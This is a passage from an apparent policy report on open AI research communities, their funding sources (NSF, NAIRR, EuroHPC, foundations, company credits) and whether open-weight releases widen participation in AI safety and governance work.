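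An ordinary open licence gives everyone the same permission in advance, so a company could take the recordings, build a speech recogniser and sell it to the speakers. Under a community-controlled licence, users have to ask first. A body acting for the community then decides, typically by considering who the users are, what they plan to do and whether the speakers will benefit.

Masakhane's developer told Linåker and colleagues that many African datasets already existed, but that African researchers had to pay to use them and their universities considered this too expensive. Masakhane therefore created its own data. Open licences would have helped those researchers, but they would do less for Māori speakers if the worry is what outsiders will do with the recordings.

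Guardianship can also make independent research harder. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a speech model works equally well for all dialects. If she needs the guardians' permission, they could refuse because they expect to dislike the result, just as a company could. The risk depends largely on who speaks for the community and whether its members can replace them.

A model with such limits on its use would not meet the Open Source AI Definition. The definition makes exceptions for some data, so a community might be able to keep its recordings private and still release an open-source model trained on them, but it would then lose control over how people used the model.

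EleutherAI, by contrast, got into trouble because it had not asked permission. In 2024 journalists found that its training dataset, the Pile, contained subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos, and some of the videos' creators accused the group of theft. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners published a replacement, the Common Pile, which contains only works whose licences allow this use. A project can be very open with its users and still give no say to the people whose work it uses.

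### Recurring failures and attempted remedies

Masakhane relied on volunteers to run its community, but they left when their jobs or lives changed, so it decided to hire a full-time community manager. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group observed that many open-source AI projects last only a month or two. The developer also guessed that half of China's open-source AI community were PhD students who did little except work and sleep. People who work like this can finish a model, but few could keep it up for the years that a technical standard may take.

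When contributors leave a project, its users don't necessarily take over their work. Earlier research cited by Linåker and colleagues found that people on Hugging Face gather around a new model and soon move to the next one. EleutherAI's training library rarely receives outside contributions because the work requires so much expertise. If nobody maintains a testing tool, it will eventually stop working with new models, and regulators who relied on its results would have to find another source.

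The Marin project came close to depending on one person. By June 2025 it had one full-time engineer and a few PhD students who helped when their dissertations allowed. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), written by the project's own team, describes how one researcher kept the training going all summer. If that researcher had fallen ill, the run might well have stopped. Some of the donated machines could be withdrawn at short notice, and partway through the run the model's error began to jump. Several fixes failed before a change of architecture solved the problem. The finished model beat Google's Gemma 3 27B on 24 of 42 tests, which is impressive for such a small team.

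Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the project had more or less exhausted what one full-time person and borrowed machines could do. Open Athena then took it on and paid for a staff of ten. Hall was on holiday and then ill for weeks before the 535-billion-parameter run, and the others launched it without him. Salaries and better software solved the problem, rather than a new way of organising volunteers, but the project became dependent on one non-profit and its donors.

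Paying for all the unpaid work would be much harder. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, and SpeakLeash's community gave over 60,000 survey responses about toxic text. Many contributors were glad to help, especially speakers of languages that AI developers had ignored. They may still get a poor deal if a company profits from the result and they have neither pay nor a vote. At SpeakLeash, the founders make the critical decisions about training.

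Masakhane's developer warned against "extractive relationships" and recommended asking contributors how they would like to be recognised or paid. Hall's launch note credits individuals and describes what each did, because long author lists often hide this. Credit can help a student find a job, but it doesn't help people who can't afford to work for free. A community that relies on unpaid work will tend to exclude them, even if anyone can join its chat server.

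Open research communities may have no one in charge of safety work. Linåker and colleagues found that safety and responsible AI practices were largely absent from their interviews, apart from copyright and data licensing, and called this "striking". The finding may partly reflect their questions, which were about collaboration, motives and governance. Some communities do safety research, such as EleutherAI, which worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on removing dangerous material from training data. They found that this could make a model less able to give harmful information without making it worse at other things. But a community can publish good safety research and still have nobody responsible for checking its own models before release.

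Linåker and colleagues suggest that developers share tools for detecting misuse and preventing malicious fine-tuning, and that governments help build them. The UK institute already maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for safety tests. Such tools would save small projects a lot of work, but someone still has to run the tests and be able to delay a release if the results are bad. In a company or a public institute, a manager can usually make that decision. A volunteer project has to choose someone and give them the authority, preferably before training starts and people become impatient to publish the model.

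## Who pays for open AI research, and what does the money do to its independence?

Open AI research depends on money from government grants, public computing programmes, charitable foundations and AI companies. Most teams need more than one of these, because a grant may pay wages but not for enough computers, and free computing time doesn't pay wages. The sources also differ in who picks the recipients and how easily funders can withdraw their support.

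| Source | Who chooses recipients | What recipients get | Usual length | Can someone without an institution apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public grants | Agency staff, advised by other researchers | Wages, equipment, sometimes computing time | One to five years | Rarely |
| Public computing programmes | Reviewers, then the people who run the machines | Computing time, some software and model access | Three to twelve months | Not to the main US and EU programmes |
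| Foundations | Staff, trustees or outside advisers | Almost anything the funder agrees to | Often one or two years | Sometimes |
| AI companies | The company | Cash for a project, or credits for its own services | Up to the company | Sometimes |

### Public grants

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computer science research at American universities, also pays for open models. In 2025 it agreed to help Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, build fully open models for scientists. The NSF is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million. The project's computers, which use Nvidia's chips, started running in May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026).

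Ai2 argues that money goes further in an open project. It estimates that in "some cases" exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort, with the rest going into the final model. A closed company usually keeps its exploratory results to itself, so the next team has to pay to learn the same things. Ai2 has an obvious interest in this estimate, but the reasoning is sound as long as other teams reuse what Ai2 publishes.

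The award runs until July 2030, but the NSF commits the money in stages. By June 2026 it had committed $18.1 million of its $75 million, according to AI Analytics' *Research Infrastructure*, a copy of the agency's award data. The rest presumably depends on future budgets. *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the White House asked for a 54% cut to the NSF for 2027, although Congress had rejected similar proposals the year before. In May 2026 a House committee voted 32 to 28 for a bill with a smaller cut, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill would give the agency $7 billion, down from the $8.75 billion for 2026 reported in FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026).

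In April, APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) had already reported that the NSF was making fewer new awards in every part of the agency. It was behind even its pace in 2025, when thousands of researchers lost existing grants. A good proposal that wins over reviewers may therefore still go unfunded.

Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, runs a fund called the Alignment Project for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund's entry on the government's grants site, *The Alignment Project*, lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million per project, plus computing time from Amazon. In the first round, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners came from eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join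 UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The fund has about £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI. According to the Alignment Project's website, the first round awarded all of it, which would make the average grant about £450,000. The institute also has a smaller programme on the effects of AI in areas such as healthcare. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports that this programme awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each.

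Funding agencies nearly always pay organisations instead of individuals. They want a recipient that can employ staff, keep accounts and return unspent money. This suits universities and established non-profits, but a volunteer group on a chat server has to register as an organisation or find one that will accept the grant on its behalf.

### Public computing time

The National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, is the US government's main programme for sharing computing time. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers access to federally funded machines, and to models and software from more than 25 private partners. By September 2026 the National Science Foundation, which leads it, had counted over 800 research projects.

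That month the agency announced a permanent operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The money pays for coordination, a national portal and user support. Other budgets and the partners provide the computers. In August the NSF had also announced $100 million for regional computing hubs.

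Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, explain how researchers get time:

1. The researcher submits a plan of up to three pages, with a calculation of the computing time it needs.
2. At least two reviewers judge the plan in a monthly round.
3. A committee matches the successful projects to machines and services. Every provider has a representative on it, including the companies.
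4. The researcher hears within three months, then spends one to three weeks getting set up.
5. She has up to 12 months to use the time, and must share her results openly.

A smaller start-up award, for up to three months on one machine, takes only two weeks to approve.

The matching committee may let a company see who plans to test its models before they start, which could be a problem for independent research. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide them from the private partners, but this doesn't help someone who needs credits from OpenAI or Anthropic, which both contribute access to their models. NAIRR also publishes the title and abstract of each project it supports, so a company could find out about the study anyway, though too late to affect the award.

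Researchers can apply to the NAIRR programme only through an eligible organisation in the United States, and the programme won't consider requests from personal email addresses, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*. Eligible organisations include universities, non-profits, public agencies and small firms with federal grants. EleutherAI could apply now that it is an institute, but it probably could not have applied as the volunteer group it was until 2023.

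Europe's equivalent is EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries that buys supercomputers and allocates time on them. By February 2026 it had bought 12 supercomputers and was setting up 19 "AI factories", which combine machines suited to AI with advice and training (EuroHPC JU, 2026). It doesn't charge for the time it awards through its calls, but users must acknowledge EuroHPC in their papers, write a report and help with publicity.

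The main route for scientists is EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which had six deadlines in 2026. Experts review the applications after each deadline, and successful applicants get access within a month. That is faster than NAIRR, but access lasts only six months, so a year-long study needs two applications. Through *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, EuroHPC JU offers small companies up to 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and promises approval within four working days.

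In July 2026 the European Commission opened bidding for up to seven far larger "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that the plan assumes €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors, but that only about €1 billion has been committed so far. The investors will presumably want paying customers, so it isn't clear how much computing time independent researchers would get.

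### Foundations and fiscal sponsors

Foundations can support people and projects that public agencies can't. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research in recent years, and its staff choose the grants. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million in a single call for technical safety research. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations, has paid individuals to do independent research for a few months at a time. Some philanthropic groups also fund government programmes, as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Renaissance Philanthropy do with the UK's Alignment Project.

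A researcher without an institution can often get a larger grant through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that takes legal responsibility for a project that isn't itself a registered organisation. The funder pays the sponsor, which keeps a fee, often 5% to 15%, and pays the project's wages and bills from the rest. The researcher still directs the work. A US sponsor might also give her the institutional address that NAIRR requires, though the reviewers would still look at her experience.

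The arrangement makes her dependent on the sponsor as well as the funder. A small charity may refuse to host a study that could get it sued, such as one that breaks a company's terms of use. A sponsor can also close. The Open Collective Foundation, which hosted hundreds of American projects, announced in February 2024 that it would shut down by the end of the year, and all those projects had to find somewhere else to keep their money.

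### Company money and credits

Companies usually give money for a particular project. In November 2026 Google agreed to pay Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to develop Google's weather model NeuralGCM into an open-source tool for projecting climate change. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Ai2 will add the ocean to the model and release its training code. Climate scientists should benefit, but the agreement also gets more people using Google's model, and Ai2 presumably couldn't spend the money on an audit of Gemini.

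Credits are more restrictive than cash because researchers can spend them only on the company's own services. They probably also cost the company less than their face value, because some of that capacity would otherwise sell at a discount or go unsold. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that AI companies sometimes offer outside evaluators $1,000 or more in credits, as the EU's code of practice for AI developers encourages. The company may still monitor what the evaluators do and end their access.

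Companies have also scaled back donations to public programmes. In September 2025 Michael and Middelkoop listed the clouds that Nvidia, Amazon and Google provided through NAIRR as "on pause", while Microsoft's was still available. A team that had built its software around a paused cloud would have had to move its work elsewhere.

Public and company money are often hard to separate. A researcher with an Alignment Project grant receives money from a government fund, about a fifth of which came from OpenAI. She may also use some of the £5 million in Amazon computing credits that Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) describes.

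### A year's budget for three people

Suppose three researchers want to spend a year testing 20 open-weight models, to find out whether fine-tuning brings back dangerous abilities that safety training had suppressed. They use machines with eight chips each, and estimate their computing time as follows:

- tests on the original models: 20 models × 10 sets of tests × 8 chips × 5 hours = 8,000 GPU-hours;
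- fine-tuning and retesting: 20 models × 5 versions × 8 chips × 10 hours = 8,000 GPU-hours;
- failed runs and repeats, at a quarter of the time above: 4,000 GPU-hours.

That makes 20,000 GPU-hours, which is modest by NAIRR's standards. A sample application that Michael and Middelkoop call excellent is for 50,000, plus time on another type of chip. The budget below assumes a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, although actual prices vary with the chip, supplier and contract length. The salary is the $159,650 that Ai2 offered a postdoctoral researcher in Seattle in *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*. The rates for benefits and overhead are also assumptions.

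| Cost | Calculation | Amount | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 3 × $159,650 | $479,000 | Public grants, foundations |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | 25% of salaries | $120,000 | Public grants, foundations |
| GPU time | 20,000 hours × $3 | $60,000 | NAIRR or EuroHPC, company cloud credits, grants |
| Closed models to grade answers | Allowance | $15,000 | Company credits, directly or through NAIRR |
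| Storage, travel and publication | Allowance | $20,000 | Public grants, foundations |
| Overhead (rent, accounts, legal help) | 15% of the costs above | $104,000 | Public grants and foundations, up to their limits |
| **Total** | | **$798,000** | |

Salaries and benefits are three-quarters of the total. If NAIRR provided all the GPU time, the team would save $69,000 including overhead, or about 9%, and would still need to raise more than $700,000. If the price of a GPU-hour doubled, the total would rise by the same $69,000. Overhead could make a bigger difference. Some universities charge 50% or more, which would bring the total to just over $1 million.

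Computing takes a larger share of the budget for a team in a poorer country, because wages are lower but chips cost about the same to rent. If each researcher earned $50,000, GPU time would make up 21% of the budget. Such teams would gain most from free computing time, yet few can get it from these programmes. NAIRR requires an organisation in the United States, and Tunisia is the only African country on EuroHPC JU's list of those eligible to use its older machines.

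An Alignment Project grant could cover the whole budget, but only for work on the risks from AI systems that don't do what people intend. A study of whether medical chatbots treat patients fairly would probably need other funding. A £200,000 grant from the UK's smaller programme would pay for roughly a third of the year. The team should also have money for wages before applying to NAIRR, which tells applicants to apply only when they can start using the machines immediately.

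### Do funders shape the research?

Funders influence which subjects researchers study, since most publish a list of what they want. NAIRR's list has changed. The NAIRR Pilot's first call, in 2024, emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and the list ALCF published for a call that opened that May still included AI safety research. By September 2025 the list gave more space to scientific discovery and automation. It kept interpretability, security and trust but no longer mentioned safety by name. A year later, a director of the new operations centre said its work was aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up science with AI.

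This shows that the official priorities changed, but not that safety researchers lost computing time. Many safety projects would fit under "trust" or "interpretability", and researchers are good at describing their work in a funder's terms. NAIRR also accepts applications on other AI topics, but gives them lower priority. It publishes abstracts of the projects it supports, so someone could count the safety projects before and after the change.

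Ai2 is a more worrying case. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014, and its main funder today is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion fund that Allen left instructions to create. *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers, bolstering its Superintelligence team* (2026) reports that the fund used to give Ai2 an overall annual budget but now pays for individual proposals. It cites people familiar with the matter who said the funding changes had played a role in researchers' departures. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* makes the same connection. Those who left for Microsoft included Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and Hanna Hajishirzi, who led Olmo.

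A spokesperson for the fund said Ai2's work and mission had not changed. But Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that the board had to consider whether charitable money was best spent trying to keep up with the largest companies. He said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Ai2 planned to continue with Olmo and to apply AI to climate, conservation and health.

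The funder may not have caused the departures. Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and Microsoft could offer him far more computing power than any charity. Still, the change from an annual budget to funding by proposal reduced Ai2's freedom. Its scientists could once decide for themselves to spend a year on an unglamorous tool for tracing training data, but now they need the foundation to agree first. This lets the foundation shape open research even if it never asks to see a result.

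There is less evidence on whether AI funders influence findings, and the best evidence from another field comes from medicine. A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely than studies with other funding to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. AI evaluation has similar commercial pressures, but much of it is cheaper to repeat, at least on open-weight models, so a slanted result is easier to catch.

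The Alignment Project could provide a direct test of whether funding affects what researchers publish. About 40 shortlisted applicants did not get a grant, and they should be fairly similar to the 60 who did. In a few years, someone could compare how often each group published results unwelcome to OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, which all back the fund. A difference would show the effect of having the grant, but not the effect of OpenAI's share in particular.

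Funders can reduce the risk to independence by pooling their money and letting others choose the projects. The Alignment Project pools its money, but according to its entry on the grants site, "coalition partners may consider funding higher value projects", which suggests that donors have some say over the biggest awards. Even a donor with no say may affect researchers who hope to apply to it later. Comparing funded and unfunded applicants would miss this effect if both groups were careful not to displease the donor.

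### The case for public AI

Tan and colleagues argue that open-source AI cannot rely on grants and company generosity, and needs lasting public institutions. They call this "public AI" and compare it to highways, libraries and water. They point out that a programmer can download, change and share most open-source software with a cheap laptop, but needs expensive computers to train, adapt or run a large language model. Most people therefore can't do much with released weights.

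Companies currently fill the gap by releasing open models, but they can stop. Tan and colleagues cite reports that Llama 4 would be Meta's last Llama release as the company moved towards closed models. The non-profit alternatives have fewer users. In January 2026, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 170,000 for Ai2's Olmo 3 7B.

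The audio model CLAP had 14 million. LAION, a non-profit, made it using public supercomputers. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that public support can put community projects on a par with companies. That may be true of small specialised models, but CLAP is much cheaper to train than a leading language model, so it is weak evidence of whether public money could close the gap in language models.

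Tan and colleagues want public AI to include government funding for running models as well as training them, with access for auditors as a condition of public funding. The institutions that host a model would be separate from the developers under evaluation, and would keep its old versions so that researchers could repeat their tests. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States is already a small version of this. It runs open-weight models on shared machines and lets researchers study their internal activity remotely. The three-person team above could use it for some of its work and rent fewer chips.

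Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) makes a related case for universities. In it, the institute's leaders note that Google DeepMind has begun to delay some papers by six months and that Meta has cut its research laboratory. They propose university centres in several countries that would share computers, data and professional engineers. Both they and Tan's group would benefit from what they recommend, since the Stanford group leads a university institute and several of Tan's co-authors work on public AI projects. Someone without a stake should check the costs, though these interests are no reason to dismiss the argument.

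Cost is the most common objection. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions building open models, has more than 10 million GPU-hours on public machines, but Tan and colleagues concede that its models are so far "unremarkable" beside those of the leading open-weight developers. They reply that governments already spend heavily on AI products and could shift some of that money to public systems. This argument is more convincing for evaluation than for training large models. The $152 million for Ai2's models would pay for about 190 years of work by a team like the one above. Such teams need open models to study, but companies already release many of the weights for free.

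Critics also worry about political control. Tan and colleagues respond that well-designed public bodies can resist it, citing CERN, the European physics laboratory. The NSF's recent history is less reassuring. Besides the cancelled grants and proposed cuts, FABBS reported the removal of the National Science Board, which oversees the agency, although the House bill increased the board's budget by $50,000. Many governments fund CERN, so none can easily take it over or shut it down. A national programme lacks that protection, and a researcher whose findings embarrass the government may be no safer in one than at a company.

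The third objection is duplication. Several European countries trained models for their own languages, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this divided public computing time among so many projects that none had enough for a leading model. European projects have since started to pool their resources. For evaluation, though, some duplication is useful. When two teams with different funders test the same model and get the same answer, a regulator has better reason to believe it. Governments could share computers and still pay several teams separately to test the models.

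## Does releasing model weights bring more people into safety and policy work?

Supporters of open weights argue that when companies release model weights for free, far more people can do research on AI, and that some of them will go on to influence how governments regulate it.

### The case for open weights

Anyone with an internet connection can download an open-weight model without describing their plans to the developer, proving that a university employs them, or living in a country the developer serves. Alex Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI with the Human Rights Foundation, argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy) that closed models generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people. This overstates the problem for casual users, since the main chatbots have free versions, but a researcher who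 needs to send thousands of test questions usually has to pay. The company running a closed model can also see her questions, and a government can ask the company for them.

Open models are often cheaper too. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower on a common index. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese models can cost up to 50 times less, so the saving depends heavily on the model.

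People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them whatever the developer or a government later decides. Dong and colleagues note that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, and that companies' filters against chemical and biological weapons can also block legitimate scientists in those fields.

People can also adapt an open model to needs that its developer ignored. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on their phones. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

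The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies this reasoning to governance, arguing that open release directly extends oversight of the most advanced models to civil society, regulators and researchers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, open-weight models also distribute power. If this is right, releasing weights may be the easiest way to widen participation in governance, since the public pays nothing and no committee has to admit anyone. But most of the examples show people using AI rather than studying its risks or helping to write its rules. The activists Gladstein describes, for example, build apps and organise protests.

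### Who uses open models for research?

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that were used in the research, not just mentioned. Of the 157,446 papers that used one between January 2023 and June 2026, 40% relied on a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen. These single-family papers best indicate what researchers prefer, because papers that compare models usually include both open and closed models. GPT's share of single-family papers fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, when another 44% used an open-weight family.

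Chinese models made up about 61% of those open-weight choices, and Chinese institutions were much more likely to choose them. The table gives Dunivin's estimates for 2026, adjusted for field of research. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| First or last author | Chinese open-weight model | Other open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
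| No known link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Chinese researchers don't use Llama and other Western open models more than their colleagues elsewhere do, which suggests that they don't value openness for its own sake. Dunivin concludes that scientists are not making a general turn towards open science. The geographical figures are rough, because only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen had a known country for the first or last author. The motive may not matter much for participation, though, because a researcher who chose Qwen because it was cheap can still examine its activations or retrain it.

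The evidence on poorer countries is less encouraging. Dong and colleagues compared the 20 countries and regions that contribute most to language technology research. Since 2023, 68% of China's papers and about 56% of those from the United States have used open-weight language models, compared with 23% of Brazil's, the lowest share. In each year, a share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 20% to 33% higher income per person. Use of closed models had the weakest link to income, perhaps because researchers can use them without buying hardware.

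Many researchers in poorer countries seem to rely on older models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. Anyone can download BERT too, but Dong and colleagues put it in a separate category. Open release has therefore helped these researchers, but they can learn little from these models about the systems regulators worry about today.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face to see who makes open models. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads until late 2022, but by 2025 developers outside the top 20 accounted for more than half. Much of this spread began with people adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion. No African or Latin American country was among the ten largest sources of models, though many makers had no known location, so the records may miss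 some from those regions.

These studies show that many scientists use open models and that more people now make them. They don't show whether this brings new people into governance, because none of them counted people who work on safety or policy, or estimated what researchers would have done without open weights. Someone could begin to test this by finding responses to a public consultation on AI rules that cite experiments on open-weight models, and checking whether the people who submitted them had ever responded to such a consultation before.

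### The gap between open and closed models

Open models are more useful for governance if they are nearly as capable as the closed models that lawmakers worry about most. In September 2026, the usual estimate was that they were about four months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score and found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks each model could complete half the time. At the rate closed models were improving, that gap meant they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could.

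Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, counting from when Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew because no better open model appeared after that. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

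The gap also depends on which tests are used. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in computer security, one of the skills that most concern governments. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, which would make open models look closer than they are.

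All these figures compare models that people outside the companies can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so outsiders are probably further behind what exists inside a leading company.

A lag of a few months is not a serious problem for someone designing a standard test, because a standard can take years to write. She can develop the test on an open model and expect it to be relevant to recent closed ones. The lag matters much more to someone who wants to warn the public about a new closed model, because people will have been using it for months before an open model of similar ability appears. Models with similar scores can also behave differently, as the robot-arm tests showed.

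### The cost of running a large model

The best open models are often too large for ordinary computers. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) puts the memory needed just to load a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters at about 8 gigabytes (GB), or one byte per parameter. The table applies the same rate to larger models and assumes chips with 80 GB of memory each.

| Model | Parameters | Memory to load it | Hardware |
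|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B | 8 billion | 8 GB | A good laptop |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 GB | 1 chip |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 235 GB | 3 chips |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 14 chips |

These are minimums. A model needs more memory to answer questions, and retraining all its weights takes several times as much.

Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below it. The best open model was three points behind the closed leader, so a researcher with one chip loses far more capability from lacking hardware than from lacking access to closed models. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% also named infrastructure and computing costs as a difficulty, more than named any other.

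Many studies don't need the largest models, however, and few involve training one from scratch. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that 49% of papers studied how trained models run, 36% analysed or adapted models after their initial training, and only 13% dealt with the initial training itself, which is the most expensive stage. Researchers can also rent chips or pay a hosting company to run an open model. If one host turns them away or withdraws the model, another can offer the same weights.

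Renting brings back some of the problems that open weights were supposed to solve. The researcher needs a way to pay and has to trust the host with her questions. She gets full privacy and control only by running a model on her own machine, and that model will usually be weaker. Gladstein acknowledges that phone-sized models aren't powerful enough for the AI assistants activists need.

Dong and colleagues found signs of this divide in published research when they measured how unevenly institutions use each type of model. On their scale, 0 means equal use and values near 1 mean that a few institutions account for nearly all use. In 2026, open models with more than 70 billion parameters scored 0.90, while small open models and closed models scored 0.82 to 0.83. Although anyone may download large open models, their use was therefore more concentrated than that of closed models.

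### Dependence on a few companies

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and few organisations can spend that much and give away the result. In July 2026 Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue. A company that earns little from its open models may well keep the next one closed. Some companies already keep their stronger models closed. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through the companies' interfaces.

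If all companies stopped releasing weights, researchers would keep the models they had, but those models would soon be out of date. A four-month lag would grow to sixteen months after a year. Permanent access to a model is useful for repeating old tests, but it doesn't entitle researchers to the next model.

Much of the supply of open models now depends on China. Luong describes a feedback loop in which cheap, open Chinese models attract users, and widespread use leads to improvements that attract more users. According to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*, China's State Council explicitly promotes open releases, partly to reduce dependence on closed American platforms. That support could end if the government's interests changed. The models can also reflect their makers' politics. Users found that a DeepSeek model would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Outsiders can at least study such censorship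 in an open model and try to remove it with further training.

So far, other companies have replaced those that pulled back. As Meta moved towards closed models, the American startup Thinking Machines released an open-weight model in July 2026, and Amazon released Ergo in December. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Independent researchers are less vulnerable with several suppliers in at least two countries than with a single supplier.

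Distribution depends on even fewer companies. In September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Huang (2026), who runs Nvidia, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that it would remain open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia broke the promise, people could move the weights to another site fairly easily, but the community that discusses and tests them would be harder to move. The open-weights movement may also depend on Huang himself. When he briefly resigned, people in the industry feared that support for it would weaken, according to Gladstein.

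### When "open" is mostly marketing

Companies often call a model open when they have released only part of what outsiders need to study it. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023) found that people used the word in confusing ways, often as "more aspiration or marketing than technical descriptor". A later version, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, argues that people wrongly apply ideas from open-source software to AI, and that talk of openness distracts from how few companies dominate the industry.

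A company can publish a model's weights and still control the data, the computers and the tools that developers depend on. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, give the example of PyTorch, a free AI development toolkit that began at Meta. Whoever controls such a toolkit can influence which methods and tests become standard. They also point out that companies benefit from unpaid improvements to their open models. Widder co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for his earlier argument.

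Releases have become less complete. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. That year, downloads of models without disclosed training data exceeded those of fully open-source models for the first time.

Loose use of "open" can mislead lawmakers. A legislator who hears that a model is open may assume that outsiders can check its training data, and may see less need to make the developer disclose it. Precise labels like the G7's would help. Researchers can do a lot with weights alone, so the objection doesn't refute the participation argument, but a count of "open" releases overstates how much outsiders can examine. The critics also note that other powerful groups influence policy by claiming that open AI is dangerous, so lawmakers should be wary of that claim as well as claims that a model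 is open.

### Does access give people a say?

A researcher who finds a fault in an open model can fix her own copy and publish the result, which she could not do with a closed model. But she can't make the developer fix the original or warn its users, and downloading the model gives her no say in how the developer builds the next one or in what the law requires. The claim that open release "directly extends oversight" is therefore too strong if oversight includes the power to require changes.

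Wider participation in AI governance was a major concern at the workshop Smith and colleagues describe. Seventy-five people registered, from universities, companies, government and civil society. In groups of seven to nine, participants imagined a desirable world ten years ahead, proposed ways to reach it, and listed research questions. They wanted governance to go beyond "tokenistic consultation" and give communities real decision-making power. They also proposed that governments buy only AI systems that are properly documented and meet open data standards, with narrow exceptions where openness could endanger vulnerable groups.

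The organisers deliberately didn't seek a consensus, and the proposals conflict in four main ways:

- Some participants valued openness in itself, while others valued it only if it served aims such as equality. One proposal would protect open developers from legal action, and another would hold developers liable for foreseeable harm.
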